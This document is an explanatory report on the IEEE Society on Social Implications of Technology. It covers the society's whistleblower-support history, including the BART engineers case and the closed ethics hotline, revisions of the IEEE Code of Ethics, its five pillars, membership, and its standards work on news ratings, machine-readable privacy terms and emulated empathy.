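# The IEEE Society on Social Implications of Technology: its mission, five pillars and route to influence

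## Whistleblowers and the IEEE Code of Ethics, from 1971

The IEEE Society on Social Implications of Technology (SSIT) brings together engineers, scientists and other scholars who study how technology affects people and the planet. It is part of IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional association with more than 486,000 members that also publishes research and technical standards. SSIT holds conferences, publishes journals, gives awards and helps write standards. Since 2017 it has organised this work under five "pillars", including sustainable development and universal access. It began in the early 1970s as a committee, which became known for defending engineers who had lost their jobs for reporting dangers to the public.

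Most of IEEE's roughly 40 technical societies cover a branch of engineering, such as magnetics or signal processing. A society can charge dues and run its own conferences and publications, but under the bylaws of IEEE (2022), every unit is "an integral part of IEEE and not a separate organization". Under the constitution of IEEE (2010), the Board of Directors can create and abolish groups of members. IEEE's constitutional purposes include promoting ethical conduct, but it may not engage in collective bargaining over pay and working conditions. SSIT can therefore pass resolutions, give prizes and lobby IEEE, but it needs the board or the board's Executive Committee to commit IEEE as a whole, for instance to a court filing.

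### A petition and a committee

Writing for IEEE SSIT, Clinton Andrews, its president in 2022, traced the society's origins to the 1960s, when many engineers and scientists grew uneasy about the technological society they were helping to build. Nuclear war, pollution, unsafe products and ethical lapses in industry and government filled the headlines. In *Review of Engineers for Change*, Unger (2013), a Columbia University professor who co-founded the committee, recalled a workplace grievance as well, that managers too often overrode engineers' judgement on safety, usually to save money in the short run. Most engineers are employees, so one who takes a code of ethics seriously is likely to get into trouble at work. Unger thought it wrong to teach engineers ethics without also creating some protection for those who act on it.

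In February 1972 more than 600 IEEE members petitioned for a group on the social implications of technology. Kaufman (1977), in *A brief sketch of CSIT's history*, quotes its aim of promoting "a sensitivity to the impact of their technology on society", along with ways to predict and evaluate that impact. The petition was well timed, because the aerospace industry was laying off engineers and members wanted IEEE to do something for them. That year members voted, with more than 80 percent in favour, to add professional activities to a constitution that had covered only technical ones, according to *IEEE Ethics*, an IEEE Spectrum article by Walter Elden, a retired engineer and long-time campaigner on the issue.

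On 24 June 1972 IEEE's Technical Activities Board voted to create the Committee on Social Implications of Technology (CSIT). Its first newsletter came out that December. On 12 January 1981 the Executive Committee approved CSIT's conversion into a society. *News, notes, and comments* (1981) lists three conditions for the approval: a satisfactory constitution within six months, a check that the new society would not encroach on other units' fields, and the addition of the history of electrotechnology to its own field. CSIT became SSIT in 1982.

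IEEE SSIT's history page dates the founding to 1971, and so does *Remembering an Ethical Engineering Advocate* (Herkert and Andrews, 2023), although Andrews had used the June 1972 date a year earlier. Neither account explains the difference. The most likely reason is that an informal group was already active. Unger recalls a Committee on Social Responsibility in Engineering that became CSIT after a few years.

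### Three engineers at BART

The committee found its cause in San Francisco, where Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) was building a 75-mile railway with trains that would run at up to 80 miles an hour under automatic control. In 1967 Westinghouse won a $26 million contract for the control system. Unger pieced together what happened next in *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*, using more than 40 letters, memos, reports and news articles. He did not interview the people involved, and a few details remain uncertain.

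Holger Hjortsvang, a BART systems engineer, thought nobody was properly overseeing Westinghouse's work. He sent his superiors five memos, the earliest in April 1969, and in one report he predicted that once the system was in full operation, a failure would stop a train every three and a half hours on average. Max Blankenzee, a programmer analyst who worked with him, got vague answers to his own memos and a warning not to become a "troublemaker". Robert Bruder, an electrical engineer in another department, objected to how BART and its contractors supervised the installation and testing of equipment, and to opening dates he considered unrealistic.

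Late in 1971 the three bypassed their managers and went to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board of directors. Helix gave the board a report and took the story to the press. At a public meeting in late February 1972, the board heard both sides and voted ten to two to back management (one source gives eight to two). Management then worked out who had gone to Helix. On 3 March it told the three men to resign or be fired, and when they refused to resign, it dismissed them without written reasons.

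The California Society of Professional Engineers, to which Bruder belonged, investigated and sent its findings to the state senate. The legislature then held its own inquiry, and a panel of senior engineers studied the control system. All of them broadly confirmed the whistleblowers' concerns. On 2 October 1972, three weeks after the first stretch of line opened, the control system failed and a train overran the station at Fremont, injuring several passengers.

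The engineers sued BART for $885,000. Unger told their story in CSIT's newsletter in September 1973. In March 1974, CSIT passed a resolution demanding that IEEE's board set up a permanent system for supporting engineers whose ethical conduct had put them in jeopardy, and that it intervene for the three engineers in the meantime. A second IEEE committee, on ethics and employment practices, reviewed Unger's file and agreed.

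On 9 January 1975, IEEE filed an amicus curiae brief, a submission from someone who is not a party to the lawsuit. Without addressing the facts of the case, IEEE argued that an engineer's employment contract contains an implied term that the engineer will protect public safety, so an employer who fires someone for doing so breaks the contract. Elden reproduces the key passage in *Challenges IEEE Faced Supporting Ethical Behavior and Professionalism*, a memoir on the Engineering and Technology History Wiki. IEEE asked the court to instruct the jury that the rule applied if the engineer was dismissed "solely or in substantial part" for ethical conduct.

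No court ruled on the argument. Shortly after the filing, BART offered to settle, reportedly for $75,000, less than a tenth of the claim, and the three accepted. Elden states in his IEEE Spectrum article that the brief led to the settlement. Unger was more cautious, writing in an essay of the late 1990s that the brief "is credited with" precipitating it and using the word "reportedly" in 2013. Neither cites anyone at BART, and both men spent decades urging IEEE to take more action of this kind.

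The claim therefore rests on timing. Unger also gives reasons for the settlement that are unrelated to the brief. The engineers were short of money, could not be sure of winning, and had weakened their case by falsely denying to management that they were behind Helix's intervention. These reasons explain why the engineers accepted BART's offer but not why BART made it, and the brief may well have influenced that decision. The settlement also meant that the profession lost its chance of a legal precedent.

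### The Member Conduct Committee, Virginia Edgerton and the Barus Award

One of IEEE's predecessors, the American Institute of Electrical Engineers, adopted a code of ethics in 1912 and revised it in 1950. IEEE issued its own canons when it was formed in 1963 and a modernised code in 1974. Herkert and Andrews trace the 1974 code in part to Unger's reporting on BART and credit him with helping to draft it, though he disagreed with some of its provisions. Elden gives more weight to the constitutional vote of 1972.

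Procedures for supporting engineers took longer to establish. In the spring of 1977 Unger, Elden and others met in a New York hotel and sketched two procedures on large sheets of paper, one for disciplining members who broke the code and one for helping members whose employers punished them for following it. IEEE's board set up the Member Conduct Committee in February 1978 to do both.

Its first request for support came from Virginia Edgerton, a systems analyst working for a committee of senior New York City officials. The committee was installing a computer system for prosecutors, and in the spring of 1977 Edgerton learned that it would share a machine with the system police dispatchers used to find the nearest patrol car. The extra load might slow the response to emergency calls, and Edgerton wanted someone to study whether it would. Her supervisor told her to drop it. She sought advice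 from IEEE and wrote a memorandum, which he rejected. She then sent copies to the members of the committee, and he fired her for disobeying orders.

A CSIT group under Unger investigated, and the Member Conduct Committee reviewed its work. Unger reports in *Virginia Edgerton* that both concluded the code fully justified what she had done. The city never put the extra load on the police computer, but Unger could not establish why. Edgerton later founded a small data-processing company.

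CSIT also began to honour such people with its Award for Outstanding Service in the Public Interest. The BART engineers were the first to receive it, in 1978, with a certificate and $750 each, and Edgerton received it in 1979. SSIT later renamed the award after Carl Barus, who chaired the awards committee in the late 1980s and vetted candidates carefully because most of them were involved in a controversy. Rick Parks won in 1986 for challenging procedures he considered unsafe at his employer in the nuclear industry. Benjamin Linder and Rebecca Leaf, who were not whistleblowers, received the award for engineering work in Nicaragua. Elden counted 11 awards up to 2013, by which time the prize was a plaque and $5,000.

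According to Unger, the Member Conduct Committee's work supporting engineers was almost dormant for 18 years, and the committee used its disciplinary powers once in that time. He first attributed this to a near-total lack of publicity, but later wrote that IEEE had put people hostile to supporting engineers in charge of the committee.

### The ethics hotline

A second attempt began in January 1995, when IEEE's board created an Ethics Committee. Unger, by then a board member, joined the committee and chaired it in 1997 and 1998. The committee had the code sent to every IEEE member once a year and started an ethics column in IEEE's newspaper. In August 1996 it opened a hotline.

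Volunteers answered the hotline's queries, mostly by email. They gave no legal advice and never spoke for IEEE. One or two enquiries came in each week. Many were about stolen credit for papers, but some were serious. One engineer's managers had told him to falsify test results on computer chips to defraud the supplier. A hospital software group was behind schedule on an intensive care monitoring system and planned to catch up by reducing testing. Two callers later applied to the Member Conduct Committee and won support, the first engineers to do so since Edgerton. According to Elden, Salvador Castro also reached the committee through the hotline. Castro's employer had fired him after he found a defect in an infant incubator, and IEEE's board voted to support him.

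In July 1997 IEEE's Insurance Committee recommended closing the hotline as too risky. The Executive Committee closed it in August without hearing from the Ethics Committee, then appointed a task force to review that committee's work. The task force obtained insurance quotes of around $5,000 a year for $1 million of cover and recommended reopening the hotline at once. In February 1998 the Executive Committee held a closed session with IEEE's attorney, from which the president excluded Unger, and then refused to reopen the hotline. Unger asked for a copy of the task force's report but did not get one.

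Unger is the main source for IEEE's reasons, though he lost the argument. He reports that the lawyers feared lawsuits over the advice, the treasurer called the insurers' offers unsatisfactory without explaining why, and a vice president doubted that the Ethics Committee's bylaw covered a hotline. A plan for a support fund, financed by voluntary member contributions, had already stalled because a lawyer worried about IEEE's tax-exempt status.

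The fear of lawsuits had some basis. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers had paid $4.74 million in damages and legal costs in the Hydrolevel case, which ended in 1983. But that case arose from a decision about a technical standard, and IEEE kept writing standards without liability insurance for them. The accountants' institute told Unger that it took more than 7,000 ethics calls a year and that none had ever led to a lawsuit, and the university professors' association gave him a similar answer. On his evidence, liability looks like a weak reason for shutting a hotline that IEEE could have insured cheaply.

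Elden suspected another motive. In his ETHW memoir, he recalls hearing a former IEEE president tell the Member Conduct Committee that IEEE should not come between an engineer and an employer on ethical matters. Elden lost his seat on that committee in December 1998, two years before his term was due to end. Herkert and Andrews give a milder account, in which the reforms were "too much, too soon" for the board.

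IEEE then merged the Ethics Committee into the Member Conduct Committee. A bylaw barred the merged committee from inviting complaints and from giving "advice to individuals", and Unger quoted it as still in force in 2013. An outside body, the Online Ethics Center, took over much of the hotline's work. Unger judged that SSIT itself had become a conventional scholarly organisation, apart from the Barus Award. A decade later, Herkert and Andrews thought that IEEE had at last begun to make the kind of progress Unger had worked for.

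### Rewriting the code

IEEE's leaders had disagreed about the purpose of the code well before the hotline. In November 1987 the board added an article on how members should treat one another and the staff. It was responding to Irwin Feerst, a dissident member who attacked IEEE's volunteer leaders in his newsletter and wrote damaging letters to some of their employers. Feerst complained that the board had acted too fast for members to comment. Emerson Pugh, who became IEEE's president in 1989, sat on the committee that looked into the complaint. He realised that he had never read the code and decided to rewrite it.

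In ETHW's *Oral-History:Emerson W. Pugh*, Pugh said he wanted a short, lofty code that would work in any country. Many members wanted a code that IEEE would enforce, with money for engineers who suffered for obeying it. Pugh thought this was unrealistic. A colleague in Budapest had persuaded him that a code is what people aspire to, regardless of what they actually do. People who had worked on the previous code lobbied unsuccessfully against the new one, partly because they wanted something enforceable. The board approved the ten-point text in 1990. IEEE dates the approval to August, but Pugh remembered it happening at the board's last meeting of the year.

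Herkert and Andrews say Unger contributed to this revision too, but Pugh does not mention him when recounting it. In the first of the ten points, members promised to "accept responsibility in making engineering decisions consistent with" public safety, health and welfare. About 15 years later the board deleted the word "engineering" because IEEE's membership had broadened. The board approved a further revision on 25 November 2013.

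IEEE's board voted unanimously in November 2017 to add AI to the code. SSIT's part in this revision is better documented than its part in any other. The volunteers who led the work, through an Ad Hoc Committee on Ethics Programs, included Greg Adamson, SSIT's president in 2015–16, and Joseph Herkert, a long-standing SSIT member. They put a draft to IEEE's members, and the board considered the change at two meetings. Rising public interest in the ethics of AI, and the new bodies IEEE had set up to deal with it, also contributed to the change. Adamson writes in *Is Ethics an Emerging Property?* that SSIT had a standing invitation in this period to each new initiative of IEEE's Future Directions Committee.

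The revision changed two clauses. In the first, members now promised to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public", whereas the 1990 wording had asked only for consistency with them. The same clause added a promise "to strive to comply with ethical design and sustainable development practices". The second clause, on improving understanding of technology, now covered the "capabilities and societal implications of conventional and emerging technologies, including intelligent systems". It gives members a duty to inform but does not limit what they may build.

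The current text, with revisions through June 2020, adds a promise "to protect the privacy of others" to the first clause and keeps the 2017 wording on sustainable development and intelligent systems. It also adds promises not to harass anyone and not to retaliate against people who report a violation. The Institute (2021), IEEE's member magazine, explained that IEEE had not re-examined its policies in many years. It is unclear what part SSIT members played in this revision.

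### What the code can enforce

Every IEEE member must follow the code, and IEEE can censure, suspend or expel those who break it. Since 1 April 2021, IEEE has had a new process for reporting and judging misconduct and appealing decisions, which The Institute's *IEEE Revises Reporting Process for Professional Ethics Violations* (2021) describes.

A New York appeals court upheld IEEE's use of these powers on 30 December 2025. After complaints from other members, IEEE had found that Min Wu's statements harmed another member's reputation, removed her as president of its Signal Processing Society and barred her from leadership posts through December 2027. In *Min Wu v. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers*, published by FindLaw, the court reasoned that IEEE's bylaws work as a contract with its members, and that Wu had no right to a hearing because removal from office is not a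 "sanction" under those bylaws. The case concerned conduct between colleagues, the same issue that had led the board to amend the code in 1987, and did not involve public safety.

Employers, unlike members, have made no commitment to IEEE. IEEE may help a member who gets into trouble for following the code if the board or its representative thinks help is warranted. The Executive Committee may also file a brief on a matter of ethical principle. The BART brief was still the only one when Elden wrote his memoir some 40 years later. He had also found a line in the conduct committee's operations manual that kept the committee out of disputes between employees and employers. Elden considers that line void because the bylaws take precedence over the manual and provide for requests for support that contain allegations against employers.

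An engineer can still bring a complaint against a boss who belongs to IEEE, as Elden did. His employer had pushed him out in 1974, after he ignored pressure from his director of engineering not to present conference papers on ethics, licensing and product safety. Elden charged the director, a Senior Member of IEEE, with violating the code, but the newly formed Member Conduct Committee declined to pursue the case.

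## The mission and the five pillars adopted in 2017

Each IEEE society has a "field of interest", a short statement of its subject. IEEE SSIT's current statement dates from 11 May 2022 and begins "To facilitate understanding of the complex interaction between technology, science and society". The rest covers effects on individuals and society, ethics, the professional and social responsibility of engineers and scientists, and "open discussion of the resulting issues".

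The mission commits SSIT to understanding and discussion. It does not require the society to take a view on facial recognition or nuclear power, or to defend an engineer who objects to them, but it does not rule out advocacy. CSIT's stated aim in 1972 was almost as mild, yet two years later CSIT demanded that IEEE intervene for the BART engineers. Murty Polavarapu, SSIT's president for 2025–26, now points members to other parts of IEEE for public policy work. His column *Expanding Our Reach* (IEEE SSIT, 2025) mentions IEEE-USA, whose volunteers write position statements for lawmakers, and a committee that deals with the European authorities.

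SSIT's 2025 brochure, *IEEE Society on Social Implications of Technology*, gives its mission as improving "awareness and understanding" of technology's relationship with society by building a recognised global community. In *Something in Common*, Andrews (2021) described the bolder vision behind this mission, in which people understand technology's power and mobilise it "only for good". Andrews also acknowledged that SSIT struggles to define itself. It neither has nor wants boundaries, so it often says only that it is not a technical society. Andrews wondered whether it should become the home of a "science" of assessing social implications.

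### The five pillars

Paul Cunningham, SSIT's president for 2017–18, announced the pillars in March 2017 in *SSIT's 45th Anniversary*, a column in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine. He wrote that SSIT would focus on five areas, its visiting lecturers would speak on them, and each area would get a sub-committee. He also appealed for volunteers and money.

The five pillars probably organized subjects that SSIT already covered. IEEE Boston Section's *Society for Social Implications of Technology* lists SSIT's topics without grouping them, from humanitarian engineering to the history of technology. *IEEE Society on Social Implications of Technology Chapter*, from IEEE Region 1 in the northeastern United States, groups nearly the same topics under the five pillars.

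**Sustainable Development and Humanitarian Technology** was the area Cunningham knew best, as director of an institute that runs technology conferences in Africa. In 2015 he had set up an SSIT group on humanitarian technology, with staff and postgraduates from universities in Ethiopia, Kenya, Malawi and South Africa. Cunningham (2017) reports in *Operationalizing SSIT's 5 Pillars* that the group assessed local needs and found that rural clinics and schools lacked digital skills and infrastructure. IEEE's Humanitarian Activities Committee then agreed to pay for equipment at ten clinics in Ethiopia, Kenya and Malawi. University staff and students were to install laptops, tablets and WiFi routers in May and June 2017, alongside a training programme, and nearby schools would come next. His account came out in early June, too soon to show whether the clinics kept using the equipment or patients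 benefited.

**Ethics, Human Values and Technology** is the pillar closest to CSIT's original concerns and to the IEEE Code of Ethics. It covers professional and research ethics, ethics in technology development, and the teaching of ethics to engineers. SSIT's ethics symposium, held in Evanston, Illinois, in June 2025, falls under this pillar, as does the closing panel of SSIT's main conference in Sydney in August 2017, which discussed trust, data and privacy. Cunningham set out the pillar in IEEE SSIT's *Operationalizing SSIT's 5 Pillars* (2017) and offered to design ethics sessions for other societies' conferences. He did not mention support for engineers who get into trouble for acting ethically, which Unger had thought inseparable from teaching them ethics.

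**Technology Benefits for All** has the widest stated scope, since IEEE Region 1 lists public policy and health care under it. In practice, SSIT's committee in this area concentrates on the digital divide, the gap between people with and without digital technology. IEEE SSIT's *Universal Access to Technology* gives five statements of the committee's mission rather than one. The first ranges from electricity in remote places to complex e-health systems, and another stresses security, because people will not trust digital services that expose them to fraud. In May 2021, committee members contributed to a workshop for school students and teachers at the American Control Conference, with talks on learning and on reopening after Covid-19. The workshop was useful outreach, but it did not itself provide access to anyone who lacked it.

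**Future Societal Impact of Technology Advances** deals with safety, security and privacy "by design", which means building them in from the start. Cunningham explained this pillar in IEEE SSIT's *President's Message* (2018) and listed five groups of technology for SSIT to address: data-driven systems, cloud computing, smart and autonomous machines, human-centred technologies, and technologies that enhance people, such as augmented reality and genetics. Engineers would work with doctors, lawyers and philosophers to assess how these technologies affect human values. He gave no method for this, but he invited papers and workshops on these issues for SSIT's main conference, in Washington that November.

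**Protecting the Planet – Sustainable Technology** covers climate change, green design and reliable energy. According to IEEE SSIT's *Protecting the Planet*, a sustainable technology must be renewable or have a life cycle of decades. This is a loose test, because a coal-fired power station lasts for decades. The pillar also favours technologies that allow global economic growth. Its most visible activity is SusTech, a conference on technologies for sustainability, which met in Santa Ana, California, in April 2025.

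### Labels, overlaps and committees

The committee name "Universal Access to Technology" most resembles the pillar "Technology Benefits for All", but the two are not quite equivalent. People need access to a technology before they can benefit from using it, but they can also have access and come to harm. The older label is still in use. IEEE SSIT's *IEEE Society on Social Implications of Technology Standards Committee* listed it in the committee's scope in August 2026, and IEEE SSIT's *About SSIT*, written for IEEE's 2026 Ethics Week, also uses it. The standards page shortens another label to "Societal Impact of Technology", with no obvious change of meaning.

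The pillars overlap a good deal. The clinic project counted as sustainable development, although it was equally about access and health. IEEE Region 1 also puts technology for people with disabilities under sustainable development, though a newcomer might look for it under "Technology Benefits for All". Ethics has its own pillar, but Cunningham also mentions it when describing the humanitarian and societal-impact work.

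IEEE SSIT listed five technical committees on its website in 2026, but they do not correspond to the five pillars. The table matches committees to pillars by subject.

| Pillar announced in 2017 | Nearest committee in 2026 | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainable Development and Humanitarian Technology | Sustainability; Gender Engagement and Social Inclusion | Partial: the 2025 brochure puts humanitarian technology under "Emerging Topics" |
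| Ethics, Human Values and Technology | Ethics/Human Values | Close |
| Technology Benefits for All | Universal Access to Technology | Partial: health care and public policy have no committee of their own |
| Future Societal Impact of Technology Advances | Socio-Technical Systems | Partial: the brochure puts privacy, robotics and AI adoption under "Emerging Topics" |
| Protecting the Planet – Sustainable Technology | Sustainability | Close |

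The gender committee is the clearest addition. It wants sustainable technologies to include everyone, and works on reports and standards for energy programmes. The sustainability committee now covers much more than the environment. It describes itself in IEEE SSIT's *Sustainability* as a "Sustainability Loom" that connects IEEE's separate initiatives, and it has subgroups on finance and on AI and young people. Its leaders have co-written briefs for Think7, a group that advises the G7 governments, on subjects ranging from energy-efficient computing to central bank digital currencies. The briefs are published under individual names, so SSIT's members can argue for policies without the society adopting them.

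### How SSIT tries to reach other engineers

SSIT's simplest way of taking this work to the rest of IEEE is to send a speaker. Under the Distinguished Lecturer programme, any IEEE body can contact a speaker on SSIT's list directly, according to IEEE SSIT's *Distinguished Lecturers*. The programme mainly serves IEEE's local sections and SSIT's own chapters. Lecturers once held the title indefinitely, but SSIT's board introduced two-year terms in 2015, and the list SSIT approved in 2021 had 12 speakers. Cunningham encouraged hosts to build a "roadshow" of public lectures around any long trip. The drawback is that lecturers go where they are invited, and the engineers least interested in social implications are unlikely to invite them.

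Chapters are SSIT's local groups. Twelve members can form one, or six at a university, and chapters are expected to hold at least two technical meetings a year, according to IEEE SSIT's *Find a Local SSIT Group*. Chapters can also be joint with other IEEE societies, which gives SSIT a regular audience of engineers from other fields. Andrews called chapters the "sweet spot" between IEEE's regional and technical sides, and admitted that SSIT's leaders had neglected them for many years.

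The technical committees supply panels and conference sessions. SSIT's main conference is the International Symposium on Technology and Society (ISTAS), and the 2025 brochure lists eight others for that year, in places from Kerala to Montevideo. Some have a narrow technical subject, such as electronics for food and farming, so they may attract engineers who would never attend a general meeting on technology and society.

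SSIT publishes a newsletter, a magazine that dates from 1982 and, since 2020, a research journal, *IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society*. SSIT's board had felt that the society was falling short of its mission without a research journal. The journal published 112 articles, including editorials, in its first four years, according to its editorial *Celebrating the First Four Years of IEEE TTS* (2023). IEEE's Computer Society and its Robotics and Automation Society co-sponsor the journal, which gives it formal ties to two fields whose products SSIT studies.

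IEEE SSIT's *2025 Board of Governors* also lists liaisons from four other IEEE societies, which cover control systems, electromagnetic compatibility, remote sensing and ocean engineering. IEEE groups its societies into ten divisions, and each division has a post for a representative on SSIT's board, but four of these posts were vacant.

### A reconstructed theory of change

A theory of change is an account of the steps by which an organisation's activities are supposed to produce the results it wants. SSIT does not appear to have published one under that name, but its statements imply a chain of four steps:

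1. Volunteers build expertise on the social effects of technology.
2. Other IEEE bodies take it up.
3. Engineers design differently.
4. Society benefits.

The articles, panels and conferences are good evidence that the first step happens. On the second step, Polavarapu wrote that SSIT shares its insights with the rest of IEEE "at various events and conferences", and urged members to organise tracks at other societies' technical meetings. SSIT's sustainability committee has the goal of advising other IEEE initiatives, governments and companies. The best example of uptake is the 2017 revision of the IEEE Code of Ethics, in which SSIT members took a leading part. SSIT also claims in its brochure that its core message became IEEE's tagline, "Advancing Technology for Humanity", but does not explain how.

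The third step is the weakest. Cunningham wanted SSIT to "broaden and deepen" people's awareness of ethical issues, but that helps only if more aware engineers design differently. The BART engineers knew the risks, but their managers overruled them. Awareness can still help, since many managers are engineers and engineers make many design decisions that no manager reviews, but it will help least when safety costs the employer money.

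Technical standards might get round this problem, because a company can adopt one as policy and its engineers can then cite it. Writing for IEEE SSIT in 2022, Andrews called standards "an important route for connecting with the world of practice".

SSIT also hopes to benefit society directly, without going through engineers. It opens many of its activities to the public. In *Kalyan Sen Elected IEEE SSIT President-Elect 2025–2026*, Luis Kun, SSIT's president in 2023–24, wrote of chances to "engage, discuss and influence". Polavarapu has asked chapters to hold "Technology and Society Forums" in libraries and community centres, on topics such as the ethics of AI and the future of work.

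### The 2022 strategic plan and the membership

SSIT's board approved the *SSIT Strategic Plan* in April 2022 for the following three to five years. The four short-term goals are more chapters, more active members, educational material drawn from SSIT's publications and conferences, and more money. The long-term goals are stronger institutions, new products and services, and "a leadership role within IEEE and beyond" on the social implications of technology.

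Most of this concerns the first step of the chain. The educational material could help with the second, and the leadership role belongs there, but SSIT plans to take on that role only in the long term. This order is sensible for a small society run by volunteers, which cannot influence anyone without people and funds. However, none of the goals concerns how engineers design things, so SSIT could meet all four short-term goals without any product changing.

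The number of chapters seems to be growing slowly. IEEE SSIT had 30 chapters in 16 countries in 2024 and "more than 30", still in 16 countries, in 2026. It is putting some money into local work. In April 2026, *SSIT Announcements* reported that the society's committees for chapters, students and young professionals had chosen projects to fund that year.

Membership is harder to judge, because the latest total that SSIT seems to have published is 15 years old. IEEE SSIT (2011) reported 1,643 members in October 2011, about 150 fewer than a year earlier and more than 40 percent below the 1991 peak of 2,858. Student numbers had fallen from a peak of 337 to just over 40. The document attributed this to most IEEE members not knowing that SSIT existed, and proposed a target of 4,000 members by 2013, or 1 percent of IEEE. In 2017 Cunningham called SSIT one of IEEE's fastest-growing societies but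 gave no figures. The journal's editorial still described it as a "small society" in 2023. IEEE (2025) announced that it had reached 500,000 members, so 1 percent would now be 5,000.

Andrews published a breakdown of the 2022 membership by year of joining IEEE. The largest group had joined in 2021, which Andrews took as good news for SSIT's renewal. This evidence is weaker than it looks because recent joiners have had little time to leave, so the newest group can be the largest even in a shrinking society. The 2011 document had warned that new members might drop out after a year. The figures are better evidence of a change in who joins. Women made up an average of 38 percent of each year's joiners over the previous decade, and the largest new groups were in Asia.

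Andrews (2021), in *How Universal Is Our Message?*, found SSIT "vastly under-represented" in Asia compared with IEEE as a whole, though not in Australia and New Zealand. China, Japan and South Korea together had less than 3 percent of SSIT's members, though they have 21 percent of the world's people and a large part of its electronics industry. Andrews suggested reasons including the cost of membership, the English language, the political risk of discussing subjects such as privacy and warfare, and differing attitudes to critical thinking.

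Lack of interest does not seem to be the main reason. China ranked third in the world for downloads of the journal's articles, behind the United States and India, and Japan and South Korea each passed 1,000 downloads.

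## How AI brought SSIT into writing standards

SSIT could not sponsor a technical standard until it was 35 years old, and the push to do so came from work on AI elsewhere in IEEE. In April 2016, IEEE announced a Global Initiative on ethics in the design of autonomous systems. The IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), which sets the rules for IEEE's standards and approves them, ran the initiative as an incubator. The initiative's committees would suggest ideas for standards and codes of conduct, which other groups would then take up.

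The first project to come out of it, P7000, began that September. (The "P" marks a project that IEEE has not yet approved as a standard.) It aimed to define a process for dealing with ethical concerns from the start of a system's design. The much larger IEEE Computer Society sponsored it, according to that society's *IEEE-CS Sponsors IEEE and IEEE-SA's New Project Defining Model Processes* (2016). SSIT therefore did not create the P7000 series, but it became the home of several of its projects. The series had grown to fifteen projects by 2021.

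IEEE approved SSIT as a standards sponsor on 28 September 2017, after an effort led by Adamson and Cunningham. Victoria Hailey, who chaired the new SSIT Standards Committee, and Bennett, who worked for IEEE SA, explained the reasons in *IEEE-SSIT Tackles Standards Development* (2017). They called the Global Initiative "a major catalyst" because its projects on ethics and social issues were multiplying and SSIT looked like their "natural home". They also hoped standards would help engineers foresee unintended consequences and design them out. Three proposals were already waiting for review.

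SSIT began writing standards because of AI, but its first two projects were only loosely about AI. IEEE announced them in May 2018. P7011 would rate the trustworthiness of news sources, and P7012 would let people state their own privacy terms in machine-readable form. Cunningham linked both to public concern about how internet companies and advertisers were exploiting personal data.

### From proposal to published standard

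An IEEE standard starts as a project authorization request (PAR), which states its title, scope and purpose. The SSIT Standards Committee checks whether the proposal fits the society's five pillars and would improve transparency, accountability and human wellbeing. Proposals it approves go to NesCom, the IEEE SA committee that examines new projects. IEEE's leaders can also intervene at this stage. A proposed "peace data model", P7060, left NesCom's agenda after upper management raised concerns, according to the SSIT committee's *IEEE SSIT SC Meeting 54 Minutes* (2023).

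A working group of volunteers then writes the draft. Before the draft goes to a vote, the SSIT committee looks at it again to check that it matches the PAR and that the group followed the correct procedures. The IEEE SSIT Standards Committee's *IEEE SSIT SC Meeting 58 Notes* (2023) stress that this is not a review of the content.

The ballot group, made up of people who have signed up to vote on the draft, judges its content. IEEE 802's *Ballot Summary* (2024), a form from IEEE's committee on local networks, lists the thresholds. The group needs at least ten members, and at least 75 percent of them must vote. Fewer than 30 percent may abstain, and at least 75 percent of the votes that count must be in favour. A vote against counts only if the voter attaches a "must be satisfied" comment, which sets out an objection for the working group to resolve.

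The working group answers the comments, and a revised draft goes back to the voters in a "recirculation". RevCom, another IEEE SA committee, reviews the result. The IEEE SA Standards Board then approves it, and IEEE publishes it. Using the standard is voluntary unless a law, contract or employer requires it.

### News ratings and privacy terms

P7011's working group planned an algorithm that would check the accuracy of news stories and produce a scorecard for each online publisher. The IEEE SSIT Standards Committee's *IEEE SSIT SC Meeting 48 Minutes* (2022) record that when someone raised the question of censorship, the committee decided it was out of scope because the standard dealt only with published news. That answer is too narrow. A rating cannot stop anyone from publishing, but a publisher with a low score could lose readers and money if search engines or advertisers relied on the ratings.

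The group did not finish its first review of a full draft until about March 2025, more than seven years after IEEE approved the project. According to the IEEE SSIT Standards Committee's *IEEE SSIT SC Meeting 76 Meeting Minutes* (2025), the draft attracted many comments and might need a major rewrite, and new members were questioning the project's basic goals. IEEE still lists P7011 as an active project with no published standard. The group is meant to settle how to rate the world's press, but IEEE's roster lists only seven members, none affiliated with a news organisation.

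P7012 did become a standard. Doc Searls, the writer who initiated it, objected to the way websites set all the terms and leave visitors to accept them or go elsewhere. IEEE 7012 reverses the roles, as IEEE (2026) describes:

1. A neutral, non-commercial body keeps a list of standard agreements, much as Creative Commons does for copyright licences.
2. A person's software points to one or more agreements on the list.
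3. The company's software accepts one of them or declines. The standard does not cover haggling over terms.
4. If they agree, both sides sign electronically and keep matching records, which either can use later in an audit or a dispute.

One such agreement lets a company use personal data for "service delivery only", while another covers the use of data to train AI, according to InfoQ's *MyTerms* (2026). Once a company accepts the terms, they bind it as a contract.

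The IEEE SSIT Standards Committee's *IEEE SSIT SC Meeting 68 Meeting Minutes* (2024) show that the committee had approved the draft for ballot by July 2024. IEEE published the privacy standard in January 2026, eight years after approving the project. By then it covered AI agents as well as websites. At the launch in London, Jamie Smith, who runs a company specialising in customer-controlled data, argued that AI agents shopping and making bookings for people will need terms of this kind.

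### Emulated empathy

IEEE 7014 is much more clearly about AI. It covers systems that detect, respond to or imitate emotions and other mental states, such as software that tries to detect anger in callers' voices, or chatbots that imitate sympathy for their users. IEEE approved the project in June 2019. By the end of 2020 the working group had 28 voting members and 85 other interested participants.

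In Technology and Society's *Emulated Empathy and Ethics in Action* (2021), the group described its main difficulty. Some members believed in universal ethical answers, others thought ethics depended on local context, and they never reconciled the two views. Most agreed that they should not impose one set of ethics for every circumstance. But they worried that vague guidance would "lack teeth" or lend itself to "ethical whitewashing", so they combined requirements with tools developers could use to assess their own products.

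The standard applies to a system's development, deployment and retirement. The IEEE P7014 Working Group gives the standard's purpose as maximising human flourishing and protecting users from bias, abuse and exploitation. Its demands on developers are clearest on transparency. According to IEEE's *How do you feel about machines that can read your emotions?*, published while the group was still drafting the standard, the maker has to explain to anyone the system might affect how and why it selects emotional data, how it builds a model of a person's emotional state, and how it acts on that model. A company selling software that measures stress in call-centre workers would have to explain which features of the voice it uses, how it infers stress from them, and what happens to a worker it labels as stressed.

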